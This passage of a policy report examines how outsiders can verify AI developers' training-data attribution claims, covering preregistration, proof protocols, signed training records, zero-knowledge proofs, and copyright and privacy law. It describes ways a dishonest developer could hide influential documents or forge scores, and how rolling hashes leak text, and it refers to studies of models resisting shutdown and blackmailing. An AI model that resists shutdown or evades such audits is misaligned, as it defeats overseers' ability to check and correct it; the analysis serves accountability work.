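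Scores from a public library can still predict retraining results poorly. Quirke and colleagues compared scores from four methods in the Bergson library with the results of 400 retrained models. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for MAGIC to 0.18 for TrackStar, the method best suited to large corpora. SOURCE, which needs only a few saved checkpoints, reached 0.39. Bergson includes a command for running this comparison, so a developer could register it as a test of its chosen method on a small public model.

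The library also allows a more direct test. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, many of them about biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the model's knowledge of the subject. When they retrained the model without the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tokens, its loss on the biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10 per cent at random.

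Readers who have the code can look for mistakes, find settings that the paper left out, and test how changing a setting affects the ranking on public data. But they cannot tell whether the developer ran that version of the code, used those settings or scored the whole sample. They also cannot detect errors that arise only with the private data, such as the shortened story in the shutdown example. If the developer deleted the ten most influential documents before running the program, correct code would still rank the rest correctly.

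### Registering after the result

A developer already has the model and the corpus when it writes its registration, so it could run the entire analysis first and then register the queries that worked. Investigators in a drug trial can't do this, because they cannot know the outcome before patients have taken the drug. The developer's timestamp would be genuine, but it would prove only that the plan existed on that date.

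Outsiders cannot verify some timestamps. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the exact second at which its researchers froze their plan, but acknowledges that only their private repository records the time. A public registry would solve this problem. If a developer wants to keep its queries secret until the analysis is finished, it can register a hash of them instead. But it could then register hashes of 20 plans and reveal only the plan that succeeded. The registry should therefore show how many plans each developer has filed and require the developer to reveal all of them by a fixed date.

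Researchers can help by disclosing what they had already done. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) states that, in one experiment, three training runs took place before the plan was frozen and ten afterwards. *Natural Ungrokking* reports that the models trained for a future replication have not yet been evaluated. Readers still have to take such statements on trust.

Registration is safer when the developer cannot yet know the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes one way to ensure this in research that uses language models, which is to register the analysis for a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic could have done this for the blackmail result by registering the queries and the analysis before it trained the next Claude.

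For a model that already exists, outsiders can choose the queries after the developer has fixed everything else. In the shutdown example, science fiction ranked first for one wording in six, and a developer that chooses its own wording can always publish that one. If outsiders instead chose five wordings, and science fiction had a one-in-six chance of ranking first for each, it would rank first for three or more of them only about 3.5 per cent of the time.

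Extra queries add little computation, because they can share the same document gradients. Outsiders may have their own preferred conclusions, so the developer could invite lists of queries from several groups and draw from them by public lottery. The developer would also need the right to refuse queries designed to extract personal data, and should publish the number it refused. A journal could build this into a registered report by having its reviewers supply some of the queries when they approve the plan.

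## Proof protocols for attribution scores and training runs

Even when outsiders choose the queries, only the developer can calculate the scores, and outsiders cannot tell good scores from bad ones without repeating much of the work. Several groups have designed protocols in which the developer supplies extra evidence so that outsiders can check with less work. Some test the attribution scores, and others test the training run behind the model.

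### Scores as a forecast

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a protocol in which a prover with a lot of computing power supplies attribution scores. A verifier with much less computing power, who does not trust the prover, decides whether to accept the scores.

They treat scores as a forecast of what retraining would do. For a random subset of the training documents, the sum of the documents' scores plus a constant should predict how a model trained on only that subset would behave, such as the log-probability it would give to a completion. In the invented shutdown example from the first section, documents A and B have scores of 0.42 and 0.30, so including both should raise the log-probability of "Please don't" by 0.72. The mean squared error measures how accurate the forecasts are by averaging the squared difference between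 forecast and result over random subsets.

Finding the best scores this way can take millions of retrainings. Karchmer and colleagues cite a study that trained three million small image classifiers to score one dataset. Measuring the error of a given set of scores takes far fewer retrainings. To estimate the error to within ε, the verifier needs to retrain on roughly 1/ε² random subsets, however many documents there are.

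But a small error does not show that the prover was honest. Suppose a company pays people for their data in proportion to their scores. It calculates the best scores, halves them all, and pays out half as much. The verifier measures an error of 0.22, but cannot tell from that alone whether the original scores had an error of 0.022 or whether 0.22 is the best anyone can achieve. The best achievable error could be that large because documents can interact in ways that no sum of separate scores captures.

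Karchmer and colleagues therefore compare the error with the lowest that any set of scores could achieve, and accept the scores only if the gap is at most ε. To estimate the lowest error without finding the best scores, they use a method by Saunshi and colleagues that trains models on pairs of overlapping subsets. For each document, the second subset copies the first one's choice to include or exclude it with probability ρ, and otherwise makes a new random choice. The similarity between the two models' outputs is proportional to ρ if each document acts separately, but an effect that depends on two documents together contributes similarity proportional to ρ², because both choices have to be copied.

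Suppose that a share B₁ of the variation in outputs comes from separate documents and the remaining share, B₂, comes from pairs. With the outputs measured from their average and scaled so that the similarity is 1 when the subsets are identical,

similarity = B₁ρ + B₂ρ²

If the similarity at ρ = 0.5 is 0.45, then B₁ is 0.8 and B₂ is 0.2. Separate scores cannot capture the effects of pairs, so the lowest possible error is 0.2. The full method uses several small values of ρ and allows for larger groups of documents.

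### Two messages and a spot check

Estimating the lowest error takes roughly 1/ε³ retrainings. The protocol passes most of this work to the prover:

1. The verifier sends the prover a list of about 1/ε³ random subsets, with a random seed for each, and secretly marks about 1/ε² of them.
2. The prover trains a model on every subset and returns all the models, along with its scores.
3. The verifier retrains the marked models and stops if any of them differ from the prover's.
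4. It uses the prover's models to estimate the lowest possible error.
5. It trains about 1/ε² more models on subsets that the prover has not seen, measures the error of the prover's scores, and accepts them if this is close enough to the lowest.

Karchmer and colleagues prove two guarantees. Completeness (unrelated to the completeness check) means that if both parties follow the protocol, the verifier will very probably obtain scores within ε of the best. Soundness means that a dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, will very probably fail to make the verifier accept worse scores.

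With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the prover trains about 1,000 models. The verifier trains about 100 for the spot check and another 100 to measure the error. Without the prover's help, it would have to train about 1,000. The reduction grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, the verifier trains on the order of 10,000 models instead of a million.

The spot check works because false models can noticeably change the estimate only if there are many of them, and then the verifier is likely to find at least one. If 10 of the 1,000 models are false, 100 spot checks have about a 65 per cent chance of finding one or more, and 300 have about a 97 per cent chance. The constants in the theorem make the number of checks large enough for whatever confidence the verifier wants. Extra queries add little work because the same retrained models can be used for all of them.

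### How small ε has to be

A tolerance of 0.1 would let a developer hide the most important document in the shutdown example. If each random subset includes half the documents, an error of e in one document's score raises the mean squared error by e²/4. Replacing document A's score of 0.42 with zero would add 0.044, so the verifier would accept the false scores. Detecting the change would take a smaller ε and about 500 retrainings for each of the verifier's two tasks, again ignoring constants. Halving all ten scores would add 0.026, and detecting that would take about 1,500 retrainings per task.

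Real scores are usually much smaller. In Anthropic's 2023 study, few documents scored above 0.1. Hiding one document with a score of 0.1 would add 0.0025 to the error, and a verifier would need about 160,000 retrainings to detect the increase.

The protocol is better suited to claims about whole categories of text, which can have much larger effects. In the hypothetical model A from the section on Anthropic's blackmail result, menacing fiction added 1.5 to the log-odds of blackmail. If a developer treated all such fiction as one unit and falsely scored it zero, the error would rise by 0.56, far above a tolerance of 0.1. Two hundred retrainings might then be enough. Tice and colleagues estimated a cost of $35,000 for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. If each retraining used half the data and so cost half as much, the 200 retrainings would cost about $3.5 million and the prover's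 1,000 about $17.5 million.

An honest developer could also fail the test. Karchmer and colleagues note that scores estimated with influence functions may be too far from the best scores to pass. This seems likely for the method that Anthropic and Cohere used, since its forecasts had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with retraining results in the Bergson experiment. A failure would still show that the scores were poor forecasts, even if the developer had calculated them correctly.

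Spot checks also require the verifier to recognise a correct model. Because repeated runs can differ slightly, Karchmer and colleagues suggest comparing the models' outputs or losses within a tolerance. This tolerance gives a dishonest prover some room to cheat, and their paper has no experiments, so it does not show how much in practice.

### Both parties need the corpus

The protocol narrows the gap in computing power between the prover and the verifier but does not protect secrecy. Both parties must have the whole training set, because the verifier chooses subsets of it and trains models on them. They must also agree on the architecture and training method, and the verifier receives every model that the prover trains. A developer that cannot publish its corpus could run the protocol only with an auditor it trusts with the corpus, the training details and the models.

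The verifier's share of the work is also large in absolute terms, even if it is comparatively small. At Olmo 3's 1.05 million GPU-hours per pretraining run, 200 runs on half the data would take about 105 million GPU-hours, enough for an auditor to train a hundred such models of its own.

Karchmer and colleagues considered having the prover give a cryptographic proof that it calculated the scores as promised. They rejected this because such proofs greatly increase the prover's work and because a correct calculation can still produce bad scores. For example, a proof could confirm every step of the arithmetic even if the prover had used unrepresentative subsets.

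The protocol therefore tests whether the scores predict the results of retraining, which is close to a causal check, but it does not check how the prover obtained them. For a private corpus, outsiders also need evidence that the developer trained the model on the committed documents and calculated the scores from them.

### A signed record of training

Outsiders have another reason to want evidence about training, because even correctly calculated influence scores can be misleading. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) shows that a dishonest trainer can keep the data fixed and alter the model so that many training examples get false influence scores, with little loss of accuracy. Recalculating the scores from that model would give the same false results. The paper suggests proofs of honest training as one defence.

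*Training Witnesses* describes a system that produces a certificate while training is under way. For every update to the model, the software:

1. records short summaries of the parameters and the optimizer's state before the update, and hashes of the batch of data
2. records the same summaries of the parameters and optimizer state after the update
3. derives a random number from these records, which decides whether to check the update
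4. if so, repeats the update from the same starting point and compares the results.

The trainer has to commit to the result of each update before learning whether the software will check it. In the tests, the software checked 1 per cent of updates. The software signs each record and includes in it a hash of the previous record, so nobody can remove or change a record without breaking the chain.

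Hashing billions of parameters at every step would be slow, so the software first multiplies each parameter matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result. Someone could change the parameters without changing this product, but only by altering many of them. In a checked update, the software also compares one randomly chosen parameter, which is more likely to reveal a change when many parameters have been altered.

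The researchers tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, trained on two Nvidia H100 chips, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model.

In those tests, the false data was spread evenly over the run, but a developer could concentrate it in a few updates. If 1 per cent of updates are checked, the probability that k false updates all escape is about 0.99^k, which is about 5 per cent for 300 updates but 90 per cent for ten. If each batch held 4 million tokens, ten updates would hold 40 million. Anthropic's story experiment used only 14 million, so the data that escapes the checks could be enough to affect the model. Checking more updates would help but would slow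 training.

### What the certificate covers, and what it requires on trust

How much a reader can learn from the certificate depends on what else the developer publishes. If the training data and the model are both open, the reader can confirm that the model came from the declared data and nothing else. If only the parameters are open, the reader can confirm that the developer did not train on particular texts, such as the questions in a benchmark, but still cannot see the rest of the corpus. If the model is available only through an online service, the reader can do neither check, because they have no parameters to compare with the certificate.

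The system also requires the verifier to have the model's starting parameters and optimizer state, since a developer could otherwise hide earlier training in them. More importantly, it assumes that a trainer cannot forge the behaviour of the software that signs the records, even though that software runs on the trainer's own machines. The researchers disguised its code to make tampering difficult. In a small test, Kimi K3, an AI model, spent eight hours trying to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data and failed, but the researchers acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit. A cryptographic proof could replace the disguised program but would be slower.

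For a private corpus, the data hashes are a more serious problem. To let people search for their own texts, the certificate includes a simple hash of every overlapping window of tokens. The software treats each token as a number, multiplies it by a power of a fixed base, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Two neighbouring windows share every token except the first of one and the last of the other. If an attacker multiplies the first hash by the base and subtracts the result from the second hash, the shared tokens cancel out, leaving an equation with those two tokens as the unknowns. The models in the tests had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so the attacker could try every value for one unknown and check whether the other came out as a valid token. With a large enough prime, usually only one pair would fit.

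Anyone with the raw hashes, the base and the prime could work through a batch in order and recover its text. A developer with a private corpus would have to keep the hashes secret or replace them with something safer, such as StarCoder's filter of non-overlapping pieces.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The prover commits to the inputs and every intermediate value and expresses the computation as equations that these values must satisfy. Checking all the equations would take as long as the computation, so the verifier tests them at random points.

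These proofs rely on polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points. If a prover substitutes a false polynomial and the verifier checks it at a random point out of 2^61, the chance of missing the difference is at most three in 2^61. The sumcheck protocol repeats this check to verify long sums, including those in the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), sumcheck reduces a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

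*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) builds such proofs into a protocol called ZkAudit. The developer publishes commitments to its data and its finished model, and proves that training on the data produced the model. Anyone can then propose a question about the data and the model. If the developer agrees to answer, it publishes the answer and a proof that the answer is correct.

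They tried several kinds of question on an image classifier and a small film-recommendation system:

- For a copyright audit, the developer proved that none of the 1,020 images in a training set closely resembled a given image. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per training image.
- For a censorship audit, it proved roughly where the system ranked a given film. This cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision.
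- For a counterfactual audit, it trained the recommendation system twice, with a change in between, and proved how the results differed. This cost $8,456.

The copyright audit can prove that a work is absent from the committed corpus, which a Merkle tree of separately salted documents cannot do. The developer could show the novelist from the StarCoder section that no committed document closely matched her book, without revealing any of the documents. The counterfactual audit is a private causal check. A developer could prove that it had trained one model with science fiction and another without, and that only the first resisted being shut down.

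### The price of proving

These audits were affordable because the models were tiny. The image classifier, MobileNet v2, has about 3.5 million parameters, and proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds. Verifying the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Other systems have gone further by proving less:

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
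| ZkAudit | A training step | 3.5 million parameters | Up to 328 seconds per image |
| Kaizen | A training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds, depending on the model |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on a chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

The figures for Kaizen come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and those for VeriLoRA come from Xia and colleagues. The research is recent; *zkDL*, which claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, dates from 2023.

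Liang and colleagues prove only what the finished model does, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training run. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses some text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the text. The developer then proves how well the model predicts it. Liang and colleagues estimated the proving time by adding up times for separate operations, measured on random-looking data. They did not time a complete proof on a real model.

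Their method could confirm a query's log-probability in a private model, which readers of most attribution studies have to take on trust. It could also confirm that two committed models assign different probabilities to the same answer. But it proves nothing about the data either model was trained on, so it could support the result of a retraining experiment without showing that the developer removed the documents it claimed to have removed.

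VeriLoRA proves training steps on large models, but only for a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged. Each proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for pretraining, a proof for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would take about a billion GPU-hours, or 120,000 chips running for a year. The true figure would probably be higher, since pretraining changes every parameter. Memory is also a limit. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one such fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software processes one layer at a time.

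*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which developers often regard as a trade secret. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture. It cannot detect harmful documents that somebody planted in the data before the developer committed to it.

### Proving the scores themselves

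No published system appears to provide a zero-knowledge proof of influence scores for a language model. ZkAudit could in principle do so, because a score is a function of the data and the model. A developer could also prove that no other document in the corpus scored higher than its published top ten, which would cover much of the completeness check without revealing any more of the corpus.

VeriLoRA's proving time gives a very rough idea of how long it would take to prove attribution scores, since scoring a document involves much the same work as a training step. If proving one score took as long as proving one of VeriLoRA's steps, a sample of 5 million documents, like Cohere's, would take 170,000 to 350,000 GPU-hours. That is a sixth to a third of the computing time for pretraining Olmo 3. The estimate leaves out the Hessian and assumes the score covers only a small add-on's parameters,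 whereas Anthropic's and Cohere's studies covered many more.

A developer could reduce the GPU time by combining proofs with the random openings described in the StarCoder section. It would commit to all its scores, the auditor would again pick 299 at random, and the developer would prove those and the top ten. This would take about 10 to 21 GPU-hours per query on the same assumptions. The auditor would no longer need to see any private text, though a few false scores could still go undetected.

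Secure hardware is a faster alternative. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can run a program on hidden data and issue a certificate linking the program, the input and the output (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). A developer could run its attribution code there on the committed corpus. Readers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the design, but not the developer to run the right code.

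### Which checks the protocols serve

| Protocol | Membership | Computation | Completeness | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karchmer and colleagues | No, because both parties already have the corpus | No, it tests how good the scores are | Covers every document, but small omissions can escape | Yes, by retraining on random subsets |
| *Training Witnesses* | Yes, for texts the reader has | Covers the training run, not the scores | Can reveal undeclared training data if the declared data is open | No |
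| ZkAudit | Yes, including proof of absence | Possible in principle for influence scores | Possible in principle for a whole ranking | Yes, by training twice |
| *zkLLMPoT* | No | Covers the query's log-probability only | No | Can compare two models but not their data |

A frontier developer's most immediate problem is proving that the finished model was trained on the committed corpus. *Training Witnesses* is the only one of these systems with overheads low enough for ordinary pretraining, but its largest test used a 2-billion-parameter model on two chips. A large developer would have to show that the method works across thousands of chips, protect the data hashes, and give outsiders a better reason to trust the signing software. Someone would also have to build and test a proof, or a secure-hardware certificate, for the influence calculation.

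Even then, none of these proofs would show which queries the developer had tried and dropped, so the developer would still need to register its queries in advance or let outsiders choose them.

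## Copyright, privacy and disclosure law: what developers may and must publish

Publishing evidence for an attribution claim can expose a developer to lawsuits. Copyright is the main risk in the United States, and data protection is a second one in the European Union. The EU and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but neither requires evidence about individual documents.

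### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books to train its models. Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books, but it had also downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies from two "shadow libraries", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on whether the copying was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the work.

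Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, quotes Judge Alsup's summary of his ruling. Training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use, and scanning the purchased copies was also fair use. But Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library", and Alsup left the piracy claims to a jury. Under this ruling, how the developer obtained a book matters more than whether the book was in the corpus.

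The parties settled before trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Damages under the Copyright Act can reach $150,000 per work, so a jury could in theory have awarded about $72 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*).

The settlement covers only the 482,460 books on a public Works List, which identifies each by its copyright registration number. Authors could search the list for their own books, so it might seem to show whether a book was in Claude's training corpus.

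A title on the list shows only that Anthropic downloaded a pirated copy. Anthropic represented that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) nevertheless describes them as datasets "that Anthropic used for training". Alsup's ruling gives some support to that description. He wrote, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), that Anthropic kept pirated copies after deciding not to train on them "ever again", which suggests that it had done so before. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic used the copies only for models it never released.

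A title's absence from the list is also weak evidence that the book was not in the pirated collections. The list is about 7 per cent as long as those collections because the settlement excluded foreign books and books without a timely US registration. Writer Beware reports that these made up the vast majority of the collections.

### How an attribution release becomes evidence

If a developer published an influence study naming ten novels, each novelist would have proof that their book was in the training data. They wouldn't have to fight for that proof in court, because American rules of evidence allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it. If the developer had downloaded any of the novels from a pirate site, naming them could also lead to a claim over everything else it had downloaded there.

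Leaving out the title does little good if readers can recognise the text, as they can with the novel passage Anthropic printed in 2023. That passage does not contradict what Anthropic told the court, because the study used research models.

The settlement released claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but Anthropic could still face claims about other books, about what its models write, or about anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated copies of those books. If a research model did train on one of them, nobody could use Anthropic's copy to recalculate the book's influence score.

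### Inspecting OpenAI's training data under court order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers needed to know which of their articles the companies had used. OpenAI offered to let them search its training data on machines it controlled.

In a joint letter to the court in November 2024, the News Plaintiffs said they had spent 27 person-days searching and had found millions of their works. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and asked the court to make OpenAI identify the works itself. OpenAI replied that there was no precedent for searching several hundred terabytes of unstructured text, that the plaintiffs' own malformed searches had caused the disruptions, and that their requests amounted to almost 500 million separate questions.

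Later that month, the plaintiffs reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* instead attributes the loss to a settings change that the Times had requested, and maintains that the Times only needed to run its searches again.

The rules for a related inspection are public. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) covers data that Microsoft held for the later stages of training OpenAI's models. Under its terms:

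- The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts work in a secure room, on a computer that Microsoft supplies.
- They may write down the number of matches, file sizes and match scores, but may not copy any training data into their notes.
- They may ask for limited extracts for use in court, and must give the file name and line numbers of each.
- Everything they take away is for the lawyers' and approved experts' eyes only.

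An inspection like this is a much stronger membership check than a printed passage, because the plaintiffs choose what to look for and search the files themselves. They still have to trust that the files are the ones the model was trained on, though a company that misleads a court risks penalties. Experts could recalculate influence scores under much the same rules if the room had a copy of the model and enough computing power.

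The public learns very little from it. The joint letter says that the plaintiffs found "millions" of works, but not which works they were, which datasets contained them or how many copies of each there were. Confidential material can also become public later. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes internal messages that became public in September 2026, including one in which the head of ChatGPT called AI products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work.

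A private analysis can still end up in court. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its training data efficiently, even though it had already searched that data for their articles. The motion gives only one side's case, and much of the evidence is redacted. Whoever is right, a company's lawyers could conclude that it is safest not to run attribution studies at all. A rule that stopped plaintiffs from using voluntary attribution studies to prove infringement would make companies less wary of running them, but it would also deprive authors of useful evidence.

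The court has not yet decided whether training on the articles was lawful. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to rule on fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Alsup's ruling does not bind Stein. Another California judge ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's ruling, and Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors who sued want to appeal, citing divergent rulings.

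### Copyright in passages, lists, hashes and scores

Whether a developer may train on copyrighted works is a separate legal question from whether it may publish evidence about that training. Even if the training was lawful, the developer could infringe copyright by reproducing too much of the works as evidence. Publishing a list of titles could still be lawful if the training was not.

| Item | United States | European Union |
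|---|---|---|
| Printed passage | Argued case by case under fair use | Allowed as quotation if the developer meets several conditions |
| Title or author's name | Settled: not protected by copyright | Seldom protected |
| Web address | A plain link is generally safe | Depends on whether the linked copy is lawful and what the developer knows |
| Content hash | Probably safe, but no court has ruled on publishing one | Probably safe, but untested |
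| Influence score | Contains no protected text | Contains no protected text |

A developer that prints a passage to analyse it has a good argument for fair use in the United States. A 512-token extract is less than half of one per cent of a typical novel, and nobody would buy an influence study instead of the book. But even a short extract can infringe copyright. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted about 300 words from a 200,000-word memoir by Gerald Ford, because the memoir was unpublished and the magazine had taken its most valuable part. The fair use argument is also weaker for a poem or a forum post, since 512 tokens could be the whole work.

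The EU has no general fair-use rule, but its 2001 copyright directive lets member states permit quotation for purposes such as criticism or review. The work must already be lawfully public, the quotation must be no longer than its purpose requires, and the writer must name the source and the author unless this is impossible. In *Pelham v Hütter* (2019), the EU Court of Justice added that the quotation must enter into a dialogue with the work. A researcher who explains why a passage might have influenced a model could probably meet that test. Anthropic's 2023 paper would have had trouble meeting the naming requirement because it gave no title or author for any passage.

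The directive's separate exception for scientific research covers only non-commercial purposes, so a company explaining the behaviour of its own product may have trouble relying on it. The 2019 exceptions for text and data mining permit copying for computer analysis, but not publishing what was copied. Very short excerpts are not automatically safe either, because the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even 11 words can be protected if they express the author's own intellectual creation.

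Lists of titles are the easiest case, because the US Copyright Office does not register titles and nobody owns the fact that a book was in a dataset. American courts have generally treated a plain link as directions to a work, not a copy of it. The EU's Court of Justice takes a similar view of links to pages that the copyright owner has made freely available. But in *GS Media* (2016) it held that someone who links to an unlawful copy can infringe copyright if they knew or should have known that it was unlawful, and that those who link for profit are presumed to have checked. A company that published the addresses of its top 1,000 documents might therefore have to check whether each one was an unlawful copy.

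Compiling the list also requires making copies. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures to check that it matched its caption. A Hamburg court rejected his claim in 2024, and an appeal court upheld the decision in December 2025.

No court appears to have ruled on publishing hashes of training documents. The closest American precedent is *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), in which a federal appeals court held that the plagiarism checker Turnitin made fair use of students' essays when it stored them and compared their digital fingerprints with those of new work. A November 2025 ruling in Munich suggests a possible limit. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, even though they stored only numbers, because simple prompts could reproduce the lyrics. By that reasoning, a list of SHA-256 hashes of long documents is not a copy, because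 nobody can turn it back into text. The overlapping-window hashes in *Training Witnesses* could be a copy, since anyone who had them in order could recover the text.

### When the evidence is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identified or identifiable living person. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. A developer that publishes such information needs a legal basis. For an attribution study, this would usually be the developer's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned.

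A published passage is personal data if it names someone or if readers could work out who wrote it. The test covers any means that someone is reasonably likely to use, such as typing a sentence into a search engine, so removing a username may not be enough. Health information gets stricter protection. A developer could publish the first-person account of chronic illness from Anthropic's 2023 study if the writer had clearly made it public, but the developer may not know whether the writer posted it or someone else copied it from a private group.

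Web addresses can be personal data even when the page belongs to someone else. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine processes the personal data on the pages it lists. It also held that the search engine may have to remove a link from the results of searches for a person's name, even if the page is lawful. Under that ruling, LAION's reply that it hosted none of the images would not settle the matter. A list of influential novels is also technically personal data, because it names living authors. The effect on their privacy is slight, so a developer could easily justify publishing their names.

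For hashes, the most important ruling is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice delivered in September 2025 under the parallel rules for EU institutions. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board asked the bank's shareholders and creditors for comments. The board replaced the writers' names with codes that only it could match to the names, then passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

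The court decided three points that matter here:

- A comment that expresses someone's opinion is information about that person.
- Coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone. It depends on whether the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the person.
- The organisation that collects the data must still tell people who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify anyone.

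The first point applies to much of a web corpus, since forum posts and reviews are full of opinions. The second seems to help a developer that publishes hashes, but Deloitte was a single recipient with limited access. Hashes published on the internet are available to everyone, including people who have the information needed to link them to a person. The court noted that data with no obvious link to a person can become personal data when an organisation passes it to somebody who can make the link.

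Whether a published hash is personal data depends on what was hashed, whether a salt was used, and who holds the salt. An unsalted hash of a predictable record, such as the New York taxi numbers, is personal data because anyone can reverse it by guessing. Most readers can learn nothing from an unsalted hash of a long essay, but someone who already has the essay can use the hash to confirm that the essay was in the corpus. A hash with a secret salt is probably not personal data for the public, because nobody without the salt can test a guess. It is still personal data for the developer, which holds both the salt and the document.

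In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued draft guidelines on pseudonymisation that were stricter than the court's later judgment. Under the draft, coded data remains personal data if extra information could link it to a person, even when someone else holds that information. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to include a test closer to the court's. A cautious developer would treat every unsalted hash of a document about a private person as personal data.

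Heavy redaction can also destroy the evidence. In the Times case, OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations and used an AI tool to remove private information. According to the News Plaintiffs, it made over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and the magistrate judge called the result "unusable". OpenAI says the process protects its users.

### Erasure and permanent records

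The GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their data, but a commitment is useful because nobody can change it. With a salted Merkle tree, the developer can largely satisfy both requirements by deleting the document and its salt while leaving the published root unchanged. The root still depends on the deleted document, but nobody can now show which text it came from. The French data-protection authority, CNIL, considered similar designs in its 2018 guidance on blockchains. It concluded that deleting the secret brings people closer to effective erasure, but did not decide that this meets the legal requirement.

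A Bloom filter is harder to correct because changing a piece's bits back to 0 would also erase other pieces that share them. The developer would have to build a new filter without the document. The GDPR requires an organisation that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell others about an erasure request, but people who had already downloaded the old filter would still have their copies.

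Erasure also weakens the random audits described in the StarCoder section, in which an entry that the developer cannot open counts as false. If a developer had erased 1,000 of 5 million documents in response to genuine requests, an audit of 299 random entries would still have about a 6 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them. But if auditors excused every erased entry, a dishonest developer could claim that any inconvenient document had been erased on request. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to publish the positions of erased entries as the requests come in, well before an auditor picks a sample.

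Developers can refuse an erasure request where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression, or where erasure would seriously impair scientific research. An attribution study might qualify for the research exception, though the argument would be stronger for keeping a document in a secure archive than for leaving a private person's words on a public website.

### The EU's summary of training content

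The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025. It covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and asks for:

- the types of data, with their size in broad ranges
- the names of large public datasets
- whether the developer licensed private data
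- the crawlers it used, when they collected data, and the main web domains
- whether it used data from its own users
- whether it used synthetic data, and which models produced it
- how it dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

The ranges are very wide. The middle range for text, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, includes both Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens and a corpus one-thousandth that size.

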